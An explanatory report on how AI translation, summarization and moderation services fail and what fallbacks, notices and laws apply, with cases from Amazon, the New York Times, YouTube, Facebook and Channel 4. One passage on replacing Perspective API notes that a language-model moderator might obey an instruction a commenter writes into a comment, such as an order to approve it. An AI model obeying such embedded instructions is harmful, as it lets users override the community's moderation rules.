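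Amazon's Prime Video began offering AI video recaps in November 2025 for shows including *Fallout*, *Bosch* and *Upload*, according to *Prime Video Pulls AI Show Recaps After Fans Spot Fallout Errors* (Alston, 2025). The *Fallout* recap placed flashbacks in the 1950s that take place in 2077, and Gizmodo reports that it also included an invented emotional climax. Amazon removed the recap after viewers noticed the errors, and soon removed all the others too, according to Engadget's *Amazon pulls its bad AI video recaps after Fallout fallout*.

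Removing all the recaps was reasonable, because Amazon had no particular reason to trust the *Bosch* recap more than the *Fallout* one, and viewers lost little, since they could still watch the episodes. NHK's decision to end all its AI subtitles over one Chinese place name was harder on viewers, who had no other version in their own language. Amazon's real mistake was not checking the *Fallout* recap before it went out, which anyone who had seen the first season could have done in a few minutes.

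### What a wrong summary does to a witness

A bad summary of a real event can interfere with what witnesses remember. Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) tested this in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* with two 25-second animated clips. In both, a red car approaches a junction, turns right and hits a pedestrian, who falls, gets up and meets the driver. The main difference is that one clip shows a stop sign and the other a yield sign.

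The researchers first asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for factual, neutral summaries of at least 300 words, five times per model for each clip. Of the 20 summaries, 19 left out that the car hit the pedestrian. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes one in which the pedestrian never enters the road. Each summary contained between seven and 21 mistakes, and on average the models omitted 51.6% of the 19 details that the researchers had marked as central. Three hundred words is plenty for a 25-second clip, so lack of space cannot explain the omissions.

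Twenty summaries of two cartoons, all from one prompt, are too few to give an error rate for video summaries in general, and Flash-Lite is one of Google's small, cheap models. The errors may also come from how the video was sampled. Software often passes a model only about one frame per second, so a collision can fall between frames. If that happened here, a higher frame rate might fix much of the problem, but a better summarizer would not.

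Хусаинов (2026), in *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях*, a detailed account in Russian, reports that 360 adults in the United States began the second part of the study, 331 finished, and the researchers analyzed 328 after removing those who failed attention checks. Each person watched one of the clips. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary of it and answered 12 two-choice questions about the original video. Some summaries gave the correct sign, and in others the researchers had replaced it with the sign from the other clip.

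Among people who read the correct summary, 83.6% remembered the sign correctly, compared with 44.8% of those who read the wrong one. If the groups were of similar size, the margin of error on this 39-point gap is about ten points either way. Participants remembered the rest of the clip well, answering 91.4% of the other 11 questions correctly. Those who read the wrong summary did about equally well whether the researchers attributed it to AI (46.3% correct) or to a professional transcriber (43.4%).

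Psychologists have argued since the 1980s about whether misleading text alters a memory or only supplies an answer to people who never noticed the detail. A witness who names the wrong sign in court does the same damage either way. A more important limit is that the researchers planted the error, so the experiment measures what one plausible wrong detail can do, not how often the models' own mistakes have that effect. It also doesn't cover omission, the models' most common mistake. Nobody tested whether people who saw a car hit a man forget the collision after reading a summary that leaves it out, and it seems unlikely that many would.

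In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (2026), Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident and, a day later, tested how an AI-generated report affected them. A conference abstract by the same team, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), reports that errors distorted people's memory of the incident and that two safeguards, one of which was actively reviewing the report, gave only partial protection.

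The crash experiment cannot directly show whether a doubtful summary is better than none, because every participant read a summary. Suppose that without one, 75% would have remembered the sign. Reading a summary would then help on average only if its chance of having the wrong sign were below about 22%. If 80% would have remembered, the limit falls to about 9%, and if people remember as well on their own as with a correct summary, a summary that might be wrong isn't worth the risk. People who saw the event are therefore usually better off without a doubtful summary. They also can't count on their own caution. In *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries shown alongside user reviews, the summaries were the stronger influence about twice as often as participants thought.

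People who were not there have more to gain from a summary, but watching the clip may be a better option. Reading 300 words at an ordinary speed takes more than a minute, about three times as long as watching the clip.

After a flood, the flood service could use a model to condense the night's radio traffic into two pages for the city's review. Everyone at the meeting would probably read the summary first, so staff should write down what they remember before anyone sends it out. The city should keep those accounts with the recordings so that reviewers can check the summary against both.

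### Summaries that outlast their source

A correct summary can also become wrong when the article changes. Suppose a news site reports at 9 a.m. that three hikers are missing, and its software adds a summary at the top of the article. At 11 the reporter adds that a helicopter has found all three alive. Unless the edit triggers a new summary, the old one will contradict the article by listing the hikers as missing.

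Storing a fingerprint of the source with each summary, as the city does with its translations, would catch this. It is safer to make a new summary after every edit, which costs very little, than to watch only the sentences the summary came from. Watching only those sentences would avoid a new summary after every corrected typo, but it would fail in the hikers' case, where the reporter added a sentence and left the old ones unchanged. Until the new summary passes its checks, the page can show the headline, which the reporter should have updated anyway. The age limits for other stored text apply to summaries too.

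Copies that have already left the page are harder to fix. *MemDoctor* found that 80% of the distorted notes were still in the agent's memory at the end of a conversation, and the agent cited the distorted note in 97% of its wrong answers. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) simulates a related fault in agents, where an old record stays active after an update should have replaced it. The flood service could easily have the same fault. If the officer moves the shelter from Lincoln School to the library at 9:10 p.m., and a model writes a late-evening digest from the earlier alerts, the digest may send people to the school. The software should build every digest from the officer's latest bulletins and never from other summaries.

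An app can usually replace a notification it sent earlier, but a text message stays on the phone unchanged. The city's correction should therefore name both places: "Shelter has moved from Lincoln School to the library."

### A summary in quotation marks

A summary does the most damage to the record when it is presented as a direct quotation. On April 14, 2026, the New York Times published an article by its Canada bureau chief that quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservative Party, as calling politicians who had switched parties "turncoats" in a March speech. Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* reports that the article ran in print on page A7 and stayed online uncorrected until May 1. According to the editors' note, reproduced in Willison (2026), an AI tool had summarized Poilievre's views and "rendered" the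 summary as a quotation. The Times blamed the reporter for not checking the tool's output and replaced the false quotation with quotations from a speech he gave in April.

The original was available, and using it would have taken a few minutes, but nothing in the text gave a reason to look. A paraphrase in quotation marks looks like a quotation, and this one probably sounded like Poilievre, because the model had summarized views he does hold.

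Exact matching against the source catches an invented quotation after the model has written it. A better design prevents it by having the model return only the positions in the source where a quotation begins and ends. Ordinary code then copies the words between them and adds the quotation marks, and any quotation marks the model writes itself count as errors. This makes invented quotations impossible, as long as the source is accurate, but the model can still cut a sentence misleadingly or attribute it to the wrong person. The risk of misattribution is greatest in articles with many speakers. Columbia Journalism Review reports that the Sacramento Bee, which uses an AI tool to produce stories, changed an article after publication because an editor thought it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement.

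When a quotation doesn't match the source, the software should drop the whole sentence, and the reporter can go back to the source for another. Deleting only the quotation marks could leave a false paraphrase. It would have done so in the Times case, because Poilievre did not call those politicians turncoats in the speech.

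## When moderation fails

When translation or summarization fails, the software can show the original text. Moderation has no such fallback, because the original is the text in doubt. Publishing it unchecked may harm readers. Holding it harms its author and anyone who needed the information, and blocking it also treats an innocent author as a rule breaker.

Holding a reply until a moderator can review it does little harm if the reply is a joke under a news article. But if a resident reports at 9 p.m. that water covers the Mill Road underpass, releasing the report at midnight is hardly better than deleting it.

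### Chats, posts, livestreams and children's services

When a moderation filter fails, a service can still deliver messages between two adults who already write to each other. They need the filter least, and each message reaches only one person, who can block the sender. A first message from a stranger is riskier because many scams begin that way, so the service can hold it or deliver it without its links and pictures.

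Some chat services are stricter and hide messages they can't check. One is PlayFab Party, a chat system that Microsoft supplies to game developers. According to Microsoft's documentation, if a service error stops the filter from checking a message, players who have filtering on see the whole message as asterisks. They see the same thing when the filter judges a message offensive but can't pick out the offending words, so during an outage a player may think that a friend is swearing at them. Microsoft gives developers a separate flag for each case, so a game could show "message not checked" during an outage and let adults choose to read the text anyway.

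A public post can reach thousands of strangers, who may copy it before anyone removes it. This strengthens the case for holding the post, but it may also carry news that thousands of people need, which strengthens the case against holding it. Whether to hold it should depend on who is posting and what the post contains.

A livestream can't wait in a review queue and still be live. Delaying the broadcast by thirty seconds helps only if a reviewer is watching, and forty reviewers watching four streams each can cover only 160. When the filter is down, the platform could let established broadcasters continue, cap their audiences, and stop new accounts from going live. Some new accounts will belong to people filming a police operation or a flood, so the platform should at least let them record the video and submit it for review.

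On a children's service, failing closed is usually right. The sample code in Roblox's *Text filtering*, a guide for game developers, sends each player's text to a filter. If the call fails, the code logs a warning and passes on no text. If a game doesn't filter text, Roblox removes it until the developer adds a filter. Failing closed stops children from talking to each other during an outage, but a game can still offer a menu of phrases, such as "Follow me", that a person approved in advance.

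Roblox's chat filter has layers that can fail separately. Small specialized models judge most messages, and since an update that Roblox (2026) announced in March, they pass the ones they are unsure about to very large models. If the large models fail, the small ones can still decide the clear cases, and only the uncertain messages need a fallback. If the small models fail, the large ones are a weaker fallback, because Roblox considers them too slow to filter chat in real time.

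### Measures between publishing and holding

Limiting how often people can post reduces the number of posts that need checking. A limit of one reply every ten minutes hardly affects a resident with one thing to report, but it stops a single account from putting the bus scam under every post on the city's page. It also slows down a volunteer answering neighbors' questions, so staff should be able to exempt people they know.

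Older rules can take over from the model. Before platforms used machine learning, they relied on lists of banned words, blocked links and limits on new accounts, all of which run on the platform's own servers without a vendor. Word lists make crude mistakes, and one that blocked "drown" would hide many replies on the night of a flood. But the city could use narrower rules, holding any reply that contains a link, a phone number or a sum of money, or that mentions the shelter or the underpass, and publishing the rest. The bus scam would probably be held because it asks for a fee. The report about the underpass would also be held, but a person could read the few dozen held replies in minutes.

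Platforms can also detect known illegal files without a classifier. The software computes a fingerprint of a picture or video, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of files that experts have already identified as illegal. Unlike the fingerprints of the city's web pages, a perceptual hash stays nearly the same when someone crops or recompresses a picture. A platform can keep the list of hashes on its own machines, so if its supplier goes down, it misses only the files added since the last update.

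Hash matching cannot detect new images or written threats, and it makes mistakes. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, says in its *Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) that large services with a medium or high risk of child sexual abuse images, and some smaller services at high risk, should use perceptual hashing. It also says that people should review an appropriate share of the matches, starting with those most likely to be wrong, and that companies should recheck the balance between missed files and false matches at least every six months.

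Since September 30, 2026, similar measures have covered intimate images shared without consent. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) adds a precaution for unverified hashes. The first time a post matches one, the platform should review the post before treating it as illegal. In November, Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) extended hash matching to terrorism content, but that measure still has to go through Parliament.

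### Limited reach, and a fault at Facebook

A platform can also publish a doubtful post but show it to fewer people, for instance only to the author's followers. This fallback is attractive because the author can still speak and the post is less likely to spread. But it is hard to monitor, because a post that the software has failed to demote looks like any other post.

In October 2021, Facebook engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed, according to an internal report described in The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content over six months* (2022). The ranking software was supposed to demote posts from accounts that fact-checkers had repeatedly marked as spreading false claims, but it gave them up to 30% more views worldwide. The engineers could not find the cause. The surge subsided after a few weeks, then returned repeatedly until they fixed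 the fault on March 11, 2022. During that time the software also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media.

According to the internal report, the failure exposed as much as half of all News Feed views to potential "integrity risks". That figure measures the fault's potential reach, not how much harmful content people saw. Meta, Facebook's owner, confirmed the fault but said it had caused small, temporary increases in internal metrics on five occasions, with no meaningful long-term effect. The two descriptions could both be accurate, because a 30% rise in views of a small category barely changes a site-wide average. Meta also said the fault did not affect posts that met its threshold for deletion.

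The fault entered the code in 2019 and had no noticeable effect for two years, so a test at launch might well have missed it. A continuous check would have had a better chance of catching it. For every post on the demotion list, the ranking software can record whether it applied the demotion, and another program can count the cases where it didn't. That count should always be zero, so it is a much better alarm than a rise in misinformation, which has many possible causes.

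Facebook also demoted posts that its software had flagged as suspect but that people had not yet reviewed. When demotion failed, those posts could circulate with their normal reach while awaiting review. Any site that relies on demotion to handle a backlog needs to know that it works before the backlog forms.

### Ten thousand posts an hour

Suppose a site gets 10,000 posts an hour, its classifier fails, and the software holds every post for human review. Forty reviewers each clear 100 posts an hour, or one every 36 seconds. Together they clear 4,000, so the queue grows by 6,000 an hour.

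If the reviewers take the oldest posts first, the queue grows by 6,000 posts an hour, and a post that arrives *t* hours into the outage waits 1.5 × *t* hours. A post that arrives after four hours has 24,000 ahead of it and waits six hours. If they take the newest first, 4,000 posts an hour appear almost at once, but the other 6,000 don't appear until the classifier is back. Newest first is probably the better choice for comments on a live event, since a comment six hours late is worthless.

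Keeping up would take 100 reviewers on duty at every hour of the day. A week has 168 hours, so filling one position around the clock takes a little over four people working 40 hours each. Filling 100 positions takes 420 people, not counting holiday cover, while filling 40 takes 168. Few companies would employ another 252 people to cover outages that last a few hours.

Now suppose the software holds only posts that come from new accounts or contain a link, which make up 3,000 of the 10,000. Suppose also that 300 of each hour's posts are harmful, 240 of those are held, and reviewers recognize every harmful post they read.

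| Rule during the outage | Held per hour | Waiting after four hours | Harmful posts published per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold everything | 10,000 | 24,000 | 0 |
| Hold new accounts and links | 3,000 | Almost none | 60 |
| Hold nothing | 0 | 0 | 300 |

Under the middle rule, the queue never builds up, and reviewers have time to read another 1,000 posts an hour. They can use that time to check posts that users report, and would then remove some of the 60 after publication.

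The flood service scores the harm of publishing a harmful reply at 40 and of holding any reply at 2, so holding a group of replies is worthwhile when more than 5% of them are harmful. Under the middle rule, 8% of the held replies are harmful, compared with under 1% of the rest. The total harm per hour is 12,000 for publishing everything, 8,400 for the middle rule, and at least 20,000 for holding everything. The true figure for holding everything is higher, because a reply held for six hours harms its author more than one held for ten minutes.

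These results depend on the invented shares, and real ones change with the news. During a disaster many people open accounts to ask for help, so the held group may grow to 5,000 posts an hour and the queue will start to build again. The software can then shorten the time an account counts as new, say from 30 days to seven, until reviewers can keep up with the held posts. Spammers who notice the rule will post from old accounts they have bought or stolen, and write web addresses in ways the software doesn't recognize as links. The site should keep the details private, and an outage of a few hours gives spammers little time to work them out.

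The rule is also unfair to honest newcomers. A site can reduce that harm by counting an account as established once a person has approved two or three of its posts, even if the account is only a day old.

### When the reviewers went home

YouTube normally uses machine learning to flag videos and human reviewers to judge many of them. When the pandemic kept reviewers at home in 2020, the company relied on software as a substitute. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes the two options it had. It could remove only as much as the remaining reviewers could check, or it could let the software remove more videos without review and accept more mistakes. It chose the second option.

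YouTube's video removals rose from 6.1 million in the first quarter to 11.4 million in the second, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*. Software was the first to detect 95% of the removed videos (Axios, *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation*, 2020). Removals more than tripled in the violent extremism and child safety categories, where YouTube deliberately accepted less accuracy. These removals included harmless videos of dares and challenges.

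After YouTube shifted away from human moderators, appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000, and the share that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* reports that YouTube reinstated 161,000 videos, about four times as many as in the previous quarter.

Those 161,000 videos are about 1.4% of the removals, but they are a minimum for the number of mistakes, because uploaders appealed fewer than 3% of removals. If one in ten of the videos that nobody appealed was also harmless, YouTube wrongly removed about 1.3 million in total. One in ten is a guess, but a large number is plausible, because YouTube says its reviewers clear millions of software-flagged videos in a normal quarter. Nobody outside the company can say how many harmful videos the broader removals caught that narrower ones would have missed, so outsiders can't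 weigh that benefit against the mistakes.

YouTube reduced the harm from the mistakes in two ways that other sites could copy. It stopped issuing strikes, which can eventually close a channel, for videos that no person had reviewed, unless it was very confident that they broke the rules. A closed channel may lose its audience for good, whereas a wrongly removed video can be restored in a day. YouTube also assigned more people to appeals in advance.

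When appeals fail along with moderation, the number of restored posts becomes a misleading measure of accuracy. According to EFF, Instagram handled no appeals in the second quarter of 2020, and Facebook handled very few. Instagram removed more than 380,000 posts that quarter as alleged terrorist content. The quarter before, it had removed 440,000, and users had appealed about 8,100 of those removals. Most restored posts normally come back because of an appeal, so without appeals Instagram's count of restored posts would fall even if its software made more mistakes.

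Mass errors also happen when staff are at work. In May 2025, after weeks of complaints from users, Pinterest admitted that an internal error had made it deactivate accounts. The next month, Facebook suspended many groups that had done nothing wrong, including ones about parenting, pets and bargains. Some of the suspension notices mentioned terrorism. Meta blamed a technical error.

A limit like the one Google's book suggests for automated changes would shorten such episodes. If a site normally suspends 200 accounts a day, it could stop automatic suspensions at 600 and call a person. The limit would also protect spammers during a real attack, so after reaching it the software should hide new posts from accounts it would otherwise suspend. A moderator can restore the posts of thousands of accounts with one command.

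### Suppliers that close or cut a customer off

Perspective API is a free service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, that scores comments by how toxic a reader is likely to find them. Publishers and forums have used it for years to decide which comments to hold. Jigsaw will close it on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to lower demand for a standalone tool now that AI has improved, and says Jigsaw won't help customers move to another service.

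Unlike an outage, Perspective's shutdown has a known date, but a site whose staff have forgotten that they use it will discover the failure on January 1. The effect depends on the site's error handling. If a failed call leaves the toxicity score at zero, the site will publish every comment. Cloudflare's zero scores had the opposite effect, making some sites turn real visitors away.

Some forums are replacing Perspective with general-purpose language models. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a thread on the support site for Discourse forum software, one participant reports that customers use an AI feature that sorts posts by instructions each community writes. Another had found Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 inadequate for their community and was advised to try a newer version. The thread can't show how common either experience is.

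A language model can apply a community's own rules, which a single toxicity score can't do. But it might also follow instructions that a commenter writes in the comment, such as an order to approve it. A classifier that only outputs a score doesn't have this risk because it doesn't take instructions.

The old threshold won't carry over to the new model, so a forum should take a few hundred comments that its moderators have already judged and score them with both systems before the end of December, while it can still compare the two. If it keeps the results, it can use the moderators' decisions to set a new threshold and the two sets of scores to see which kinds of comment it is about to treat differently.

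Researchers face the same problem, because many studies of online abuse and of language models used Perspective for their measurements. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) discusses what its closure leaves behind, as well as unannounced changes that Jigsaw made to the model. Because of those changes, a score from one year might not match a score from the next, even while the service was running.

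A supplier can also drop a single customer. In June 2025 Thorn, a nonprofit that makes software for detecting child sexual abuse material, told NBC News it had ended its contract with X because X had stopped paying recent invoices. X said it was moving to its own technology. Techdirt's *Musk’s ‘Priority #1’ Disaster*, a scathing commentary, quotes NBC's finding that accounts were advertising such material under known hashtags, some posting several times a minute.

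The timing doesn't show that losing Thorn caused the flood of advertisements. Thorn's manager for the contract said it was unclear whether and how X had used the product. Still, a platform replacing a detection system should run the new one alongside the old until the new one catches at least as much, and unpaid bills can end that overlap without warning. The fault-reporting system should list the end date of a moderation contract, as it should for the city's translation contract, along with the date of the last payment.

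Many platforms also depend on the same few suppliers. Thorn's *2025 Impact* reports that 86 technology companies used its detection products that year, so a serious fault at Thorn could weaken detection at all of them at once. Smaller services may not deal with the supplier directly. Beamable, for example, runs the servers behind other companies' games. According to its *Profanity Filtering*, it checks players' chat messages and names through an outside moderation provider, and it changed providers in July 2026. A game studio should retest its own worst examples after such a change, because a new filter may block a harmless name that the old one accepted.

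### Rules on staffing and surges

Neither the UK nor the EU sets a minimum number of moderators. Under the UK's Online Safety Act 2023, a company that follows Ofcom's codes counts as meeting the corresponding duties. A company can meet them another way, but must then keep a record of what it did and why that is enough.

Ofcom recommends that large services, and others that carry several kinds of risk, set targets for both the speed and the accuracy of moderation and measure their performance against them. Both targets matter in an outage, because a team with only a speed target can meet it by approving everything. These services should also decide in advance which content reviewers see first, considering how many people would see it, how severe the harm would be and how likely it is to be illegal. They should have enough moderators to meet their targets, allowing for sudden increases in work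 caused by outside events and for the languages their UK users speak.

Spare review capacity in one language is no use in another. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 posts an hour are in Vietnamese, and only one of the forty reviewers reads Vietnamese. If the software holds 30% of those posts, 150 enter the queue each hour and the reviewer clears 100. After four hours 200 are waiting, even though the site as a whole seems able to review 1,000 more posts an hour.

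Ofcom's codes have also covered crises since November 2, 2026, according to Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*. Ofcom said in its June statement that it made the change because a company's usual moderation may not be enough in a crisis. Under Ofcom's *Draft amendments (No. 2) to the Illegal content Codes of Practice* (2026), a company at risk of hosting terrorism, hate, threats or foreign interference should prepare a written plan with warning signs to monitor, a response team with sufficiently senior members, and measures the team can apply quickly. Once the crisis ends, or after 90 days if it is still going on, the company should record the main decisions and correct any weaknesses in the plan.

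A crisis here means an extraordinary and serious threat to public safety in the UK that is closely linked to a surge of illegal content. A classifier failure alone doesn't qualify, however long the moderation queue gets. But the crisis plan would be just as useful then, and a company that has to write one could add classifier failure to its warning signs with little extra work. The European Audiovisual Observatory says Ofcom recognized that moderators may make more mistakes when they have to balance speed against accuracy, but still considered the crisis measures proportionate.

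The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 focuses more on appeals and on publishing figures. Online platforms, except those run by small companies, must let users challenge a removal free of charge for at least six months. Qualified staff must supervise the appeal decisions, and software may not make them alone. Instagram would have had trouble meeting these requirements in a quarter without appeals.

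Every six months, platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must publish how many moderators they assign to each of the EU's official languages and how accurate their automated systems are in each. Anyone can use these figures to estimate how fast a queue would grow in Estonian or Maltese if the classifier failed. The figures don't cover Arabic, Turkish or Vietnamese, which many people in the EU speak but which aren't official EU languages.

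## Telling readers and users what happened

When translation fails and a flood alert reaches a Vietnamese speaker in English, they may take it for spam or a message meant for someone else. A line or two in Vietnamese can prevent that. The notice should include what failed, what the reader is seeing instead, how old it is, where the original is, and when to expect the missing text. Few notices need all five, but the ones people usually see include none.

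| Situation | Poor notice | Better notice |
|---|---|---|
| The Vietnamese list gets the English alert | "Translation service temporarily unavailable." | "This flood warning is real. We could not translate it, so the English follows. For Vietnamese, call 555-0142. Next message by 8:15 p.m." |
| The page shows the officer's first two sentences because the summary failed | "Some content may be incomplete." | "First lines of the 7:40 p.m. bulletin. The shelter and the closed roads are in the full text below." |
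| The page shows an old translation about sandbags | "Information may be out of date." | "Translated from the English page of November 3. The English changed on December 1 and is here. New translation by Friday noon." |
| The reply filter is down | "Your comment is under review." | "Our filter is down, so a person will read your reply before it appears. You have done nothing wrong. To report a danger, call 555-0142." |

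When the translation of a flood warning fails, a notice that says only "technical difficulties" leaves readers unsure whether the warning itself is a mistake. "We could not translate this warning" makes clear that the warning still stands. Readers preparing to evacuate don't need the name of the model or vendor.

The repair time is the hardest part to write, because nobody at the city knows when a vendor's outage will end. The city should instead promise a time for its next message. The duty officer can send that message at 8:15 even if the only news is that the translator is still working.

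The notice and the alert are also too long to combine in one text message. A text holds 160 plain characters, enough for the 147-character English alert. But most accented Vietnamese letters aren't plain characters, and a single one switches the whole message to an encoding that holds only 70. A combined message would be split into short parts that the phone has to reassemble, so the city should send the notice separately, a few seconds before the English alert.

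### The flag behind the notice

The programs that produce the city's page, late-evening digest, archive and monthly statistics all use the same texts, and none of them can use a notice written for readers in Vietnamese. Each text therefore needs a small machine-readable flag attached to it.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Output | Vietnamese alert, bulletin 31 |
| State | Fallback |
| Failed step and reason | Translation, three timeouts |
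| Shown instead | English alert |
| Language of the text shown | English |
| Source version | Bulletin of 7:40 p.m. |
| Human review of the text shown | Yes, duty officer |
| Next update due | 8:15 p.m. |

The software should generate the visible notice from this record so that the two always match. It should treat a missing flag as "unknown", never as "normal", just as it should not treat a missing risk score as zero.

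The language field prevents a common minor failure, in which the page still labels the English text as Vietnamese. A screen reader will then pronounce the text by Vietnamese rules, and a browser may not offer to translate it. The flag also keeps the English text out of the translation memory, where a program could later retrieve it as the approved Vietnamese version.

The flag matters most for held replies. If the software records every reply it held during an outage as "hidden" and an engineer later trains a new filter on the year's decisions, the filter will learn to hide replies such as a resident's report of water in an underpass.

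A flag is useful only if a program or person reads it. The Internet Engineering Task Force's rules for web caches used to include a standard warning field, with one code for a stale copy and another for a copy that an intermediary had altered. The task force dropped the field in 2022 because few servers sent it and few programs showed it to users. The city should write the code that reads each field at the same time as the code that sets it, and leave out any field that no program or person uses.

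### Channel 4's missing subtitles

A flag can also be false, as British television viewers found in 2021. The case involved no AI, but it is a rare example of a regulator judging how an organization behaved when a text service that people depended on went down. Ofcom's *Provision of subtitling* (2022) describes the case in detail.

On September 25, 2021, a release of fire-suppressant gas sent a shockwave through Red Bee Media's broadcast center in West London and destroyed many of its servers. Red Bee handled transmission for several broadcasters, including the public broadcaster Channel 4, which lost its subtitles, sign language and audio description. Channel 4's backup system for subtitles also failed. Subtitles returned on most platforms on October 22 and on the satellite service Freesat on November 19, eight weeks after the accident.

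Channel 4 apologized in a tweet on the third day. It published its first real explanation on October 7, after 12 days, and did not estimate a repair date until October 19, after 24 days. Ofcom found no mention of the problem on the channel itself before October 15. The first explanation in British Sign Language came the same day, although Channel 4 could have posted a short signed film on social media without the broken equipment. Ofcom received about 500 complaints, many of them about the lack of information.

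Meanwhile, on-screen program guides continued to mark shows as subtitled until at least October 14. Channel 4 explained that it sends program details to publishers two weeks ahead and has limited control over the subtitle flags, which Red Bee had to remove at the source. The flags showed what the channel had planned and weren't linked to the actual broadcast. The flood service can avoid this by having its software write each flag when it sends the text, not when it schedules the text.

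Ofcom held that Channel 4 should not have needed nearly two weeks to describe the problem and assure people that it was working on it. Channel 4 had defended its silence by arguing that publishing hopeful guesses could have misled viewers. Its engineers did not know where the fault lay, could test only at night, and were pursuing several repairs that would have taken very different lengths of time. Ofcom accepted that the situation was very difficult, but its conclusion seems right, because a broadcaster that cannot give a repair date can still say what is broken, which programs have subtitles elsewhere, and when it will next give an update.

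Channel 4 had to subtitle 90% of its programs over the year, but reached 85.41% on Freesat. It argued that its average across six platforms, 90.32%, was what counted. Ofcom replied that an average would let full subtitles on several platforms make up for very poor service on another, whose viewers might have nowhere else to watch. Channel 4 had also first reported 91.3%, which measured the subtitles it sent out, and later conceded that this did not reflect what viewers received. Both points apply to AI services, so a city that reports on its translations should count those that arrived on phones, separately for each language.

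Ofcom found Channel 4 in breach of its license on both the quota and the communication. The channel said it was "very disappointed" but apologized again and said it had put new systems in place. In its summary of the wider review, Ofcom (2022) told all broadcasters to prepare plans for communicating about interruptions, using their own channels as well as social media and meeting the needs of the people affected. It also wanted backup facilities to carry subtitles as well as sound and picture. The law firm Wiggin reports that a later version of Ofcom's code requires "timely information" for audiences whenever such services will not be available.

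### What the law requires in December 2026

No general law for AI text resembles that British rule. Most laws that apply to translated, summarized or moderated text govern the use of AI whether or not it is working, and they affect outages only indirectly.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets two relevant transparency duties. The first requires providers, the companies that supply AI systems, to put a machine-readable mark on AI-generated text so that software can detect where it came from. In its guidelines on the article, the European Commission (2026) says summaries need a mark because they change the content, but it exempts translations because it considers them minor alterations. The duty took effect on August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave systems already on the market until December 2 to comply, a deadline that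 has just passed.

This mark records that a model wrote the text, so it can't show that a fallback was used. Text without the mark might be a translation, a person's own words or the output of a system that ignores the rule. If the officer's two sentences replace a failed summary, they correctly carry no mark, so nothing shows that a summary is missing.

The second duty requires deployers, the organizations that use the system, to visibly label AI-generated or AI-altered text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They need no label if a person has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. Some of the Commission's examples resemble the flood service. A storm warning that a model writes for a weather agency's social media page needs a label, but a public safety warning that an official has approved does not.

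The exemption requires a human reviewer who knows the subject, examines the substance and checks the facts. A spell-check, a review by another AI system or a quick approval doesn't count. The exemption no longer applies if AI makes a substantive change after the reviewer has signed off.

In a European city with the same service, the officer approves the English alert before a model translates it into Vietnamese. The officer can't read Vietnamese, so can't review the translation. The guidelines list translations reviewed by a person among the exempt texts, which implies that an unreviewed one needs a label. This is arguable, since the same document treats translation as a minor change for the purpose of marking, but a cautious city would add the label.

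Article 50 therefore does apply to a degraded service in one situation. The city needs no label if a translator normally reviews every routine bulletin, but it probably needs one if the translator falls ill and the bulletins go out unreviewed. The software can add the label automatically only if the flag records whether a person reviewed the text.

The guidelines are not binding. Organizations can also sign a voluntary code of practice and use it to show that they comply. According to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin to Me*, the Commission finalized the code on June 10, 2026, and the maximum fine for breaches is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The article applies to AI systems generally, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI Generated Content*, so a tool that does a single job could fall under it too.

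Article 15 is the part of the AI Act closest to graceful degradation. It requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this. The Digital Omnibus postponed this and the other requirements for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. Older systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030. Most tools that translate, summarize or moderate text are not high-risk under the Act, so Article 15 will not oblige a news site or a city to have a fallback for them.

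The Digital Services Act requires a hosting service that removes or demotes a post to give its author a statement of reasons, including whether software found the post or made the decision. This covers posts that a filter wrongly removes. But the duty applies only when the service acts because it considers a post illegal or against its terms. If a post is held because the filter is down, the service hasn't made that judgment, so the author is arguably owed nothing, though a decent site would explain the delay anyway. If the site's software records the hold as an ordinary removal, the author may get a false statement.

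The same law requires all but small services to publish yearly reports that include the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. A yearly figure can hide an outage. If a filter is wrong about 2% of posts on a normal day and 50% on the day of an outage, its error rate for the year is 2.13%, assuming steady traffic.

In the United States, the strictest relevant rule covers health programs that receive federal money. The Department of Health and Human Services issued it in 2024 under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. It requires a qualified human translator to review any machine translation of a text that is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, or whose accuracy is essential. The rule is about ordinary use, but it also limits what a clinic can do when its translator is away. The clinic can't give a patient an unchecked machine translation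 of discharge instructions, so it needs another qualified translator or an interpreter on the phone.

| Rule | Applies from | Does it cover a failed or degraded AI step? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, mark on AI-generated text | August 2, 2026 (December 2 for older systems) | No, only AI use in general |
| AI Act, visible label on public-interest text | August 2, 2026 | Only when human review has lapsed |
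| AI Act, robustness and backup plans | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 | Yes, but only for high-risk systems |
| Digital Services Act, reasons for removals | February 17, 2024 | Yes for wrong removals, probably not for posts held in an outage |
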